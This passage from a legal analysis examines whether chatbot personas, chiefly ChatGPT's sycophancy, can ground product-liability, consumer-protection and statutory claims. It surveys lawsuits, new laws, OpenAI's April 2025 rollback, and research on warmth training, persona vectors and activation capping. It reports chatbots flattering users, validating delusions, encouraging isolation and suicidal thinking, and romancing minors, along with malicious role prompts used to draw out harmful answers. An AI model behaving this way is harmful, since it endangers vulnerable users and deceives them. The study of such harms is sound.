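Florida also treats the persona itself as a false statement. One count alleges that OpenAI misrepresents ChatGPT as having human characteristics "through its use of first-person pronouns, emotive language, and other anthropomorphic features". Under Florida law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. OpenAI can reply that a reasonable person who opens an app called ChatGPT would not think a human is writing the responses. Florida answers that even people who know they are talking to a machine may believe it is aware. That could be true of some users, but it is harder to show that a pronoun would mislead a reasonable user.

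The complaint is inconsistent about how deliberate ChatGPT's imitation of emotion was. The Florida Attorney General explains in one paragraph that ChatGPT imitates emotion because it predicts how a human would respond, which suggests a by-product of training, but calls the behaviour purposeful in the next. Florida may not have to resolve this, because to collect penalties of up to $10,000 per violation it needs to show only that OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

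Most of the alleged deception concerns advertising and has little to do with personality. Florida objects to OpenAI's claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and to a campaign that showed the chatbot helping to run a 2,000-acre farm. The Florida Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, also concentrates on concealed risks and suppressed warnings. Only a police official quoted in it touches on personality, warning about "a machine programmed to please".

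Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, predicted that plaintiffs would use the Florida suit as a model and that it would also point legislators to practices they might ban. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) had reported in June that a coalition of attorneys general was investigating OpenAI. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in its own courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states share the same lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

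These states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping to plan attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of "pretending to be their fake friend". Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. In their analysis, though, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. A state could prove this charge without showing that ChatGPT flatters users. The evidence for it includes the company's largely abandoned non-profit status, an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that it claimed for its app.

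Texas followed on 23 October by suing OpenAI and Altman. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that the state alleges consumer protection laws were broken by a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. The claim about addictiveness could involve ChatGPT's personality, but the claim about harmful advice mainly concerns information. OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

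The best argument for consumer protection law is that a state can act against a practice that affects millions of people without having to prove that a chatbot's personality caused a particular person's death. The state can also ask a court to stop the practice. The same approach won $942 million from Meta. False advertising is also the safest basis for a suit under the First Amendment, which does not protect misleading commercial claims.

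The weakness of this approach is that a state could win without making the chatbot any less sycophantic. If the violation is a false promise of safety, OpenAI could comply by withdrawing the promise and selling the same chatbot with a frank warning. Florida can avoid this by arguing that the sycophancy is unfair even when OpenAI is honest about it. It would then have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the benefits. That is close to the risk-utility test for design defects, so the court would face much the same question as in a product liability case.

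Families may also gain little from these statutes. Civil penalties go to the state, and private remedies vary widely. The Raines' claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, could bring a court order or a refund, but not damages for Adam's death.

### What legislators have done

A legislature can decide in advance what a chatbot may do and set different rules for a 14-year-old and a novelist. It can also regulate the chatbot without first classifying it as a product. But legislators have found it much easier to regulate disclosures and crisis procedures than warmth or flattery.

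California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. It probably covers ChatGPT, although OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is mainly a tool for work. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. The operator must maintain a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users at risk to crisis services. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually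 explicit images for these users or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

An injured person can sue under SB 243 for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The statute gives plaintiffs a specific duty to cite, and a violation could also help prove negligence. But a chatbot could comply with all of the statute's rules and still repeatedly tell a lonely adult that nobody else understands him. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

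Washington's companion chatbot law, HB 2225, regulates personality much more directly. From 1 January 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors. Examples include:

- excessive praise designed to create emotional attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic relationship
- feigning loneliness or distress when the user wants to leave
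- encouraging the user to withdraw from family and friends

Several of these match what parents have alleged in court. The Daenerys character's request that Sewell Setzer stay faithful to her would plausibly violate the law. A jury would not need to weigh the general benefits of romantic role-play, because the legislature has already decided that minors should not have it. Excessive praise will be harder to judge, since a patient tutor also praises children and hopes they will return. Because the law depends on the content of conversations, it is also more open to a free-speech challenge than SB 243's disclosure rules are.

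Washington enforces the law through its Consumer Protection Act, which lets private plaintiffs sue only for injury to "business or property". In *Ambach v. French* (2009), the Supreme Court of Washington held that losses from personal injury do not qualify. Parents might recover the price of a subscription but not damages for a child's death. They could still sue for negligence and offer the violation as evidence.

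California's AB 316 removes one defence without creating a new duty. Under section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore cannot escape liability just by saying that GPT-4o invented its own divine character for Michael Lines, but it can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was partly at fault. AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, and a court may have to decide whether it applies to conversations from 2025, since California statutes are not normally retroactive.

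The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would keep product liability and settle the dispute over whether AI systems are products by defining them as products under federal law. It would allow claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. The federal government, the states and injured people could all sue. The bill's definition of harm includes emotional distress and some distortions of a person's behaviour, so it suits claims about a chatbot's persona unusually well. But courts would still have to decide when a chatbot's affection or agreement makes its design defective.

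The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from late 2026, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This wording fits an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer better than a chatbot that flatters its user, who is not a third party. Suzanne Adams was a third party, but her son killed her, so her estate would have to persuade a court that ChatGPT's encouragement of him was an action against her.

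Neither federal proposal is law. Even a well-drafted statute can quickly become outdated, because developers change their models every few months and a legislature may take years to amend a list of forbidden techniques. A general standard such as reasonable care adapts better, but judges and juries then have to decide what legislators left open.

### The European Union's product liability directive

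The European Union has kept product liability and extended it to software in Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a directive from 1985. The European Commission had also proposed a directive to make negligence-type claims over AI easier to prove, but it withdrew that proposal in 2025.

| Article | Rule | What it means for a persona claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2(1) | The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 | The older rules still govern GPT-4o as OpenAI released it in 2024 |
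| 4(1) | "Product" includes software | A claimant does not have to compare a chatbot to a physical object |
| 6(1)(a) | Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health" | A diagnosed psychosis can count, but loneliness or heartbreak alone does not |
| 7 | A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires | Courts consider foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning and the needs of its intended users |
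| 9 | A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has a plausible case | Claimants could seek records of how the company trained and tested the persona |
| 10 | Courts must sometimes presume a defect, a causal link or both | The company has to disprove what the court has presumed |
| 11(2) | A company remains responsible for defects in software updates under its control | A sycophantic update would not excuse the company merely because the original version was safe |

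Article 10 could help claimants most. They normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume the defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A claimant can also benefit from a presumption if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and they show that a defect or a causal link is likely. That would suit someone who can show that a chatbot repeatedly endorsed their delusions but can't show which part of its training made it do so.

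The directive does not fully settle how to distinguish a product from the information it supplies. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, much as the American court had reasoned about the mushroom encyclopedia. The preamble to the new directive likewise states that information is not a product.

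In *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone and Federico Ruggeri write that it is uncertain how product liability law applies to chatbots, because a court could treat a chatbot's output either as a separate information service or as part of how the product works. They expect national courts to reach different answers. The second description seems to fit a persona better, because a persona is a lasting habit of the model rather than a single piece of advice.

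European claimants also depend on national legislation. Article 22 gives member states until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into their own law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to do so in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company such as OpenAI, although the country's courts must interpret existing law to match the directive as far as they can.

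## What would make a personality defective

Even if a court holds that ChatGPT is a product and that the First Amendment does not protect the way it talks, the plaintiff must prove that the persona was defective. In California she can use either of the two tests from *Barker*. The consumer expectations test works best for a shocking exchange that jurors can judge from the transcript. The risk-benefit test works better for a habit such as flattery, which pleases most users and may harm a few. Under that test, both sides will also argue about whether the company could have built a safer persona, and there is now some experimental evidence on that question.

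### What people expect of a friendly chatbot

Terri Soule broke both ankles when another car hit her Camaro and, she said, its front wheel collapsed into the floor under her feet. In *Soule*, the Supreme Court of California held that the trial judge should not have let jurors apply the consumer expectations test, because ordinary drivers do not know how a wheel bracket should behave in a collision whose speed and angle are disputed. The same court had earlier let a bus passenger use the test after a sharp turn threw her from her seat. Most people know what riding a bus is like, so she needed only photographs showing that no handhold was within easy reach.

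Complaints about chatbots can resemble either case. If a user says plainly that he intends to kill himself and the chatbot encourages him, jurors can read the messages and decide without an expert that no ordinary user would expect this. Michael Lines's conversations with GPT-4o are more like the Camaro case. Jurors would want to hear from a psychiatrist about how a model should answer a man with bipolar disorder who believes he is the son of man, and perhaps from an engineer about whether the model could have recognised the illness.

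In *Pruitt v. General Motors Corp* (1999), the California Court of Appeal refused to apply the consumer expectations test to an airbag that had inflated in a minor collision. In *McCabe v. American Honda Motor Co* (2002), it held that a trial judge was wrong to rule the test out for an airbag that had failed to inflate. Jurors may find it easier to say that a safeguard should have worked than to say how sensitive it should be. By the same reasoning, the test suits a chatbot that ignores a cry for help better than one that is somewhat too affectionate.

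Most people probably expect a friendly chatbot to be encouraging and to praise their work a little too much, so a company can argue that a flattering persona met expectations. OpenAI might compare flattery to sugar or butter, which the *Soule* court mentions as products that are not defective just because they carry well-known health risks. But flattery works best on someone who takes it for an honest opinion, whereas people know when they are eating sugar. Meeting low expectations is also not a complete defence. In *Barker*, the Supreme Court of California gave the example of a power mower with an unguarded hole, which a jury could find defective even though anyone could see the hole.

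Consumers' expectations also change as they learn about a product's dangers. The *Soule* court describes a woman who developed toxic shock syndrome from tampons before the public knew of the risk. The Court of Appeal thought she had every right to expect that such an innocuous product would not make her seriously ill. Someone who began using ChatGPT in 2023 to draft emails can make much the same argument about delusions. The argument would be harder to make for someone who began in late 2026, after many news reports about chatbots and psychosis. The test thus gives users less protection as a product's reputation gets worse, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

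*Barker* also poses a difficulty for OpenAI's defence that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT. The court rejected a jury instruction that referred only to a product's "intended use", because manufacturers must also allow for uses they can reasonably foresee. In May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. After that, it could hardly call it unforeseeable that a lonely person would confide in ChatGPT. OpenAI has a slightly better argument for conversations in 2024.

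### Whether a companion app is different

The users of a companion app have chosen a product that is supposed to be affectionate. In a footnote to *Soule*, the court explained that when only some people use a product, jurors should consider the minimum expectations that its actual users widely share. If those expectations are outside ordinary experience, an expert may testify about them. Lawyers ordinarily could not call an expert to say what people expect of a bus, but they could call someone who has surveyed the users of companion apps.

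Such a survey would probably hurt a plaintiff who complains that the character said it loved her. It might help one who complains that the character told her to stop seeing her friends, since a person can want an imaginary boyfriend and still want to keep her friends. Users might disagree about emergencies. Some would expect the character to drop the act as soon as they mentioned suicide, while others would feel abandoned if it did. Without a widely shared expectation, the plaintiff would have to use the risk-benefit test.

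When the user is a child, it is unclear whose expectations count. A 14-year-old may expect his chatbot companion to be jealous because he asked for a jealous one, and his parents may not know the app exists. Courts could treat the parents as the relevant consumers, as they might for a toy, but this fits badly with the footnote's emphasis on people who use the product.

The maker of a companion app can't plausibly argue that emotional dependence was a misuse, because users are meant to form attachments to the app. OpenAI can at least dispute how much intimacy it should have planned for, by saying that it built ChatGPT as a general assistant.

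### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the risk-benefit test. A company can release its chatbot with a warm persona or a cooler one. Each year, 5 in every million users of the warm persona suffer a serious injury, such as a psychosis that puts them in hospital, compared with 2 in every million users of the cooler one. Jurors value each injury at $5 million. They also accept that warmth helps some users, such as a widower who sleeps better after talking to the chatbot and a shy student who asks it questions she would otherwise keep to herself. They value this benefit at $20 per person, averaged over all users.

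Switching to the cooler persona would prevent 3 injuries per million users, which is worth $15 per user, but each user would lose $20 of benefit. The warm persona therefore passes. It would fail if its warmth were worth less than $15 per user, or if switching would prevent more than 4 injuries per million users.

Now suppose the plaintiff proposes a different alternative, a chatbot that stays warm with most people but becomes more reserved and suggests outside help when a user shows signs of delusion or suicidal thinking. This persona injures 2.5 users per million, and its false alarms reduce the benefit of warmth from $20 to $19.

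| Persona (invented figures) | Serious injuries per million users | Cost of injuries per user | Benefit of warmth per user | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 5 | $25 | $20 | −$5 |
| Cooler | 2 | $10 | $0 | −$10 |
| Warm, but reserved in a crisis | 2.5 | $12.50 | $19 | +$6.50 |

The warm persona is $5 better than the cooler persona and $11.50 worse than the third persona. On these figures, a plaintiff who demands a cooler chatbot for everybody would lose, but one who demands a narrower change would have a strong case.

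Some users may also face a much higher risk than the average. Suppose one user in ten is under 18, and the warm persona injures 23 per million of these users but only 3 per million adults. The overall rate is still 5 per million. If the cooler persona injures 2 per million in both groups, switching would save $105 per minor and $5 per adult. If the warmth is worth $20 to each user, the warm persona would be defective for minors but acceptable for adults. The company's best design would then depend on how well it could tell minors from adults.

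The table counts only the benefit of warmth, because a cooler chatbot could still write code and explain algebra. A company would prefer jurors to weigh everything useful about the chatbot against the injuries, a test almost any persona would pass. The wording in *Barker* favours the narrower comparison, since it refers to the benefits "of the challenged design". How to treat the company's own income is less clear. The court's list of factors covers the cost of an improved design and its drawbacks for the product and the consumer, and subscriptions lost because of a cooler persona would not fit easily under either.

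Real jurors will not have figures this neat, so the burden of proof could decide the case. The *Barker* court put the burden on the manufacturer because the manufacturer usually knows best whether other designs are feasible and what they would cost. Suppose jurors cannot tell from the evidence whether warmth is worth $10 or $20 per user, and the cooler persona is the only alternative before them. The company should then lose in California but win in a state where the plaintiff has the burden.

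General Motors asked the court in *Soule* to reverse this rule, arguing that it would require manufacturers to prove that no safer design existed. The court refused, but explained that a manufacturer does not have to choose the safest design, as long as the benefits of its design outweigh the dangers. OpenAI could use this against a plaintiff whose proposed persona is only slightly safer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

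OpenAI has already had to replace a persona quickly. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025, and by Sunday it could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company also explained what had gone wrong in training. In post-training, OpenAI scores the model's replies with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users, and decides how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited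 sycophancy. It also saw cases where memory made the effects worse.

The small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

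For a plaintiff, this is good evidence that a company can identify a harmful trait, connect it to particular design choices and remove it cheaply. The testers' doubts would also help prove negligence. California courts generally exclude evidence of later repairs when a plaintiff uses it to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. Jurors considering a design defect could therefore probably hear about the rollback.

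The episode helps a plaintiff most if the injury happened during those few days. Lines attempted suicide in March 2025, before the update, and the version OpenAI restored in April may have been much like the one he had been using. OpenAI calls the restored version "more balanced". Lines's lawyers would have to show that it was defective too, perhaps by comparing it with the GPT-4o he used before the update of November 2024.

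OpenAI also pointed out that a single default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users, and promised to let people choose from several. Similarly, in *Barker*, a competitor sold stabilising arms as optional equipment for a loader. Such options show that a safer design is feasible, but they may not protect the people who need them. Someone in a manic episode who enjoys hearing that he has a divine mission is unlikely to open the settings and select a more critical personality.

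### Training a model to be warm

The invented example treats warmth and harm as separate quantities that jurors can compare, but they may be connected. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style while preserving its content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

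The warm models made more mistakes in all four areas. Their error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, and 11.9 points higher when the user mentioned feeling sad. They were also more likely to endorse false beliefs that the user expressed. In one example, a user who is feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

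To check whether any extra training would damage the models, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a blunt, neutral style. These cold models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so a company that relied on those tests could easily miss the problem.

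This experiment comes close to the comparison that jurors need under *Barker*. It holds the underlying model constant, changes the persona and measures the difference, and the cooler version seems no less capable. It was also fairly cheap, since the researchers trained the four open models on a server with two or three high-end graphics processors. But a wrong answer about trivia is not an injury, and the experiment did not measure the benefits of warmth.

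The result may also depend on how the researchers produced the warmth. According to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, they instructed GPT-4o, which did the rewriting, to write as the user's closest and most supportive friend would and to validate the user's feelings. A model that learns to validate feelings could easily start validating beliefs too. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, though they do not know whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty. If it did, plaintiffs could propose a much better alternative than a cold chatbot, because other users would lose very little.

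### Finding a persona inside the model

Researchers can use Anthropic's persona vectors to look for a trait inside a model as well as in its replies. While a model writes, each layer of its network holds a long list of numbers that represents the model's current state. To get a persona vector, researchers average these numbers across replies that show a trait, such as sycophancy, and subtract the average for replies that do not. Adding a multiple of the vector to the model's state strengthens the trait, and subtracting a multiple weakens it.

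The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract such a vector automatically from an ordinary description of the trait, then use it to monitor or suppress the trait without retraining the model. It also describes later work that built ten vectors, two for each of psychology's Big Five personality dimensions, and combined them to control several traits at once.

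Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the idea to whole characters. They had three openly available models play 275 roles, ranging from consultant to ghost, and averaged the internal states for each role. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the model's usual assistant. They used this difference to define a scale, the Assistant Axis, that measures how far a model has moved from its default persona.

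They then had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but drifted from it in emotional conversations and when the simulated user pressed them about whether they were conscious. How close a model stayed to the persona depended mainly on the user's latest message, so the length of a conversation may matter less than what the user is saying.

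Lu and colleagues found that pushing a model far from the assistant persona often made it sound mystical and theatrical. Lines gives a similar account of a chatbot that began to answer him as God, although Lu and colleagues did not study GPT-4o.

Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy called activation capping. If the model's position on the axis falls below a chosen threshold, the procedure raises it to the threshold, and otherwise it changes nothing. In symbols, the state *h* becomes *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0), where *v* is the direction of the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it and *τ* is the threshold. In tests on two models, using prompts that assign the model a malicious character to extract harmful answers, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional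 intelligence.

In a few replayed conversations with simulated users in distress, the uncapped models had encouraged isolation and, in one case, suicidal thinking. With capping, they still offered support, but they also suggested contacting other people.

An expert could describe this alternative design to a jury with unusual precision, but it would still be hard to rely on in court. The 60% figure comes from deliberately hostile prompts, and the evidence about vulnerable users consists of a few examples that didn't involve real users. None of the models was among the most capable of its time, and Lu and colleagues say that using the method in a commercial product remains an open challenge.

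This work's date, January 2026, is also a problem because under California's standard jury instruction, jurors consider whether a safer design was feasible when the company made the product. A plaintiff injured by GPT-4o in early 2025 would do better to point to system prompts, reward signals and earlier versions, all of which OpenAI showed it could change that April.

### No line of code, and too many connections

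Plaintiffs do not always have to identify the faulty part of a product, although developers may object, as the National Law Review anticipates, that jurors have no design to examine because no identifiable piece of programming produces a particular output. The *Barker* court noted that plaintiffs can often prove a failure of consumer expectations with circumstantial evidence, even when the accident makes it impossible to find the specific defect. For the risk-benefit test, jurors can compare two ways of making the product, which for a chatbot might be two sets of training replies or two weightings of the reward signals. Ibrahim and colleagues changed the style of the training replies and measured the effect on the answers. They did this to GPT-4o through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, without seeing its code.

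The objection is stronger when the case depends on a single message, because a plaintiff can prove that a training method makes flattery more common without proving that it caused that message.

A company could also make nearly the opposite argument, that traits are so closely connected that changing one may upset others. *Barker* gives this some support. The court discussed an earlier case in which moving a car's fuel tank might have prevented one fire but made injuries more likely in other, more common accidents. Likewise, a less affectionate chatbot might be safer for a man with delusions but worse for a teenager who will confide only in someone who seems to care.

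The experiments suggest that developers should take these connections seriously. Training for warmth made models less accurate, and OpenAI got a sycophantic model after combining several changes that had each looked harmless. But the same evidence counts against the warm persona, because its link to error is one of its dangers. The cold models and the capped models showed no general loss of ability. Neither study measured whether people felt comforted, so a company could still argue that the safer versions had lost something important.

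A plaintiff can answer both objections by proposing a complete alternative persona and having an expert test it on a wide range of conversations, including ordinary ones. She may need access to OpenAI's models and internal tests to do this well. In California, any uncertainty about side effects that remains after testing should count against the company.

### Why role-play limits are easier

Limits on role-play are easier to specify than limits on flattery. A company can write many role-play limits as plain rules, such as "do not play a romantic partner to a user who says she is 14", but to make a chatbot less flattering it has to decide how much flattery to allow. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish persona training, which changes how an assistant communicates, from role-play, in which the model takes on another identity. A tester can usually tell when a model has taken on another identity.

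An expert could therefore run a thousand scripted conversations in which the user claims to be 14, and count how often the chatbot continues the romance. The company could run the same test before releasing the model. Jurors would understand the result without learning what a persona vector is. The rule would have little effect on other users, since adults could still have romances with the chatbot and novelists could still use it to write villains.

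The choice of role also seems to affect safety. Lu and colleagues asked models to play a character and then answer a harmful question. The further the character was from the usual assistant, the more often the model gave a harmful answer, although the correlation was moderate. Some characters were much worse than others. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A rule that considers which character the model is playing therefore makes more sense than a ban on all role-play.

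The model may be able to stay in character while refusing to do harm. In one test, a capped model still accepted the role of a broker who arranges insider trading, but refused requests for illegal help or suggested legal alternatives. A companion character could stay affectionate while refusing to discourage a user from seeing his friends. The company could then require the model to drop the character completely only in an emergency.

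Even a clear rule can fail in practice. A child may lie about his age, and a user may hint at suicide in the language of the story. Where the rule appears also matters. Lu and colleagues cite research by Li and colleagues, who found that models follow a persona in the system prompt less closely after a few turns, as they pay less attention to the prompt. A rule that appears only there could weaken in the same way, so a company might have to train the model to follow it or add a separate check.

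Role-play limits would be most useful in cases like *Garcia* and *Gavalas*, where the chatbot allegedly played a lover or a wife. They would do little for Allan Brooks, because ChatGPT did not have to play a role to praise his mathematics. A ban on playing a philosophy tutor would be absurd, so Mathias Habib's family would need a narrower rule about how such a tutor should respond when a 15-year-old starts to write about suicide.

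## Whether the personality caused the harm

A plaintiff must prove both that the chatbot's persona was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Causation is unusually hard to prove in these cases because the plaintiff must show that the chatbot's manner made the difference, when the information it gave or an illness the user already had might also explain the injury.

### The comparison a jury has to make

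California juries decide whether the defect was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) for this test. In that case, a 12-year-old boy drowned on an outing with a friend's family. The jury found the friend's parents negligent but decided their negligence was not the "proximate cause" of his death. The Supreme Court of California thought that phrase could mislead jurors into looking for the last event before the injury, and told trial judges to stop using it.

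An injury can have several substantial factors, so a plaintiff does not have to prove that the chatbot was the only cause. A man's depression, his divorce and a flattering chatbot could all qualify. But a factor usually isn't substantial if the same harm would have happened without it, and the plaintiff must show that the harm, more likely than not, would not have. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), a suit over a late cancer diagnosis, the California Court of Appeal refused to compensate a family for the loss of a chance of survival of 50 percent or less. By the same reasoning, parents could not win by proving only that a better chatbot would have given their son a one-in-three chance of living.

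The proper comparison is with the same chatbot given an acceptable persona, rather than with no chatbot. A chatbot's warmth may have made no difference if it gave a suicidal man dangerous information that a curt chatbot would also have given him. But the warmth may have mattered a great deal if the chatbot's affection led him to stop confiding in a sister who would have taken him to a doctor. In that case, the sister's testimony could be as important as any engineer's testimony about the model.

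Prior illness does not defeat a claim, because a defendant is responsible for making an existing condition worse, even in someone unusually fragile. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg relies on this idea when it alleges, as Daily Journal reports, that ChatGPT's sycophancy and memory deepened his psychosis. The estate would not have to prove that ChatGPT started the psychosis. But OpenAI would owe damages only for the worsening, and jurors would have to estimate how his illness would have developed otherwise.

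### Suicide and crime as intervening acts

Even when a product contributed to a death, a later act by someone else, or by the person who died, can relieve the maker of responsibility. Courts have often treated suicide as such an act. The defence law firm Tyson & Mendes expects OpenAI to argue that suicide is a personal and unforeseeable decision. The firm expects the Raines to answer that ChatGPT's documented encouragement was decisive, and thinks a court might leave the question to a jury.

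In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an important California precedent, a man had killed himself after the defendants allegedly threatened and humiliated him. The Court of Appeal held that people who intentionally cause serious mental distress can be liable for a resulting suicide. Someone who was only negligent is liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse, but not if the person who died understood the act and could have chosen otherwise. In negligence cases, this distinction favours families whose relatives were psychotic over those whose relatives were in despair but thinking clearly. It is unclear how the distinction applies to strict liability, which requires neither intent nor carelessness.

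OpenAI can also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The parents of a 24-year-old who died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him, and the Supreme Court of California held that counsellors who are not therapists have no general duty to refer a suicidal person to a therapist. The case is a good defence against the claim that ChatGPT did too little, but a poor one against the claim that its manner made the user worse.

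Similarly, someone else's crime does not normally excuse a defendant whose conduct was unsafe because it risked that kind of crime. If a chatbot confirms a deluded man's belief that his mother is plotting against him, violence against her is one of the more obvious dangers. OpenAI has a stronger argument that it could not have known what the Florida State University gunman planned, at least if his messages looked like ordinary questions.

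A company needs to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the particular victim. In 2023, the year before OpenAI released GPT-4o, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis.

### OpenAI's answer in *Raine*

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raines' complaint on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said Adam's full chat history shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he started using it.

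The company also blamed misuse, claiming that the harm was "caused or contributed to, directly and proximately, in whole or in part" by Adam's improper use of ChatGPT, according to TechSpot. The company cited its terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about suicide. *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, from Particle.news, adds that the terms require parental consent for users under 18, and lists comparative fault and Section 230 among the company's other defences.

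The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied publicly that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as the company had programmed it to work. He also said the company had not explained the last hours of Adam's life, when, according to the family, ChatGPT encouraged him and offered to write a suicide note.

The referrals are OpenAI's best evidence, because they suggest that Adam had repeated chances to get help and that the chatbot was not steadily pushing him towards death. But the complaint, as Tyson & Mendes summarise it, describes thousands of chats. When Adam said he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT allegedly replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, while it had seen everything and was still his friend. If ChatGPT often talked this way, jurors could conclude that its manner undid its advice to confide in someone else, though OpenAI's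 account is more convincing if the exchange was exceptional.

His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT. But if he told ChatGPT about them, they also make it harder for OpenAI to call the danger unforeseeable. The complaint says that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

The misuse defence looks weaker. Under California's standard jury instruction, the misuse must have been so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and confiding in a sympathetic chatbot is hardly that. Disguising one's intentions to get round a safeguard is closer to misuse, but companies know that people do this too. The defence also fits the information claims better than the persona claims, because the terms prohibit asking ChatGPT about suicide but do not prohibit becoming attached to it.

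Comparative fault reduces damages in proportion to the injured person's own carelessness. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the Supreme Court of California applied it to strict product liability. The case involved a driver who was thrown from his car and was allegedly drunk and not wearing his seat belt. If a jury valued a family's loss at $10 million and assigned 30% of the fault to the person who died, the family would receive $7 million. Jurors would judge a 16-year-old by what is reasonable for someone his age, and many might be reluctant to assign any fault to a boy who was suicidal.

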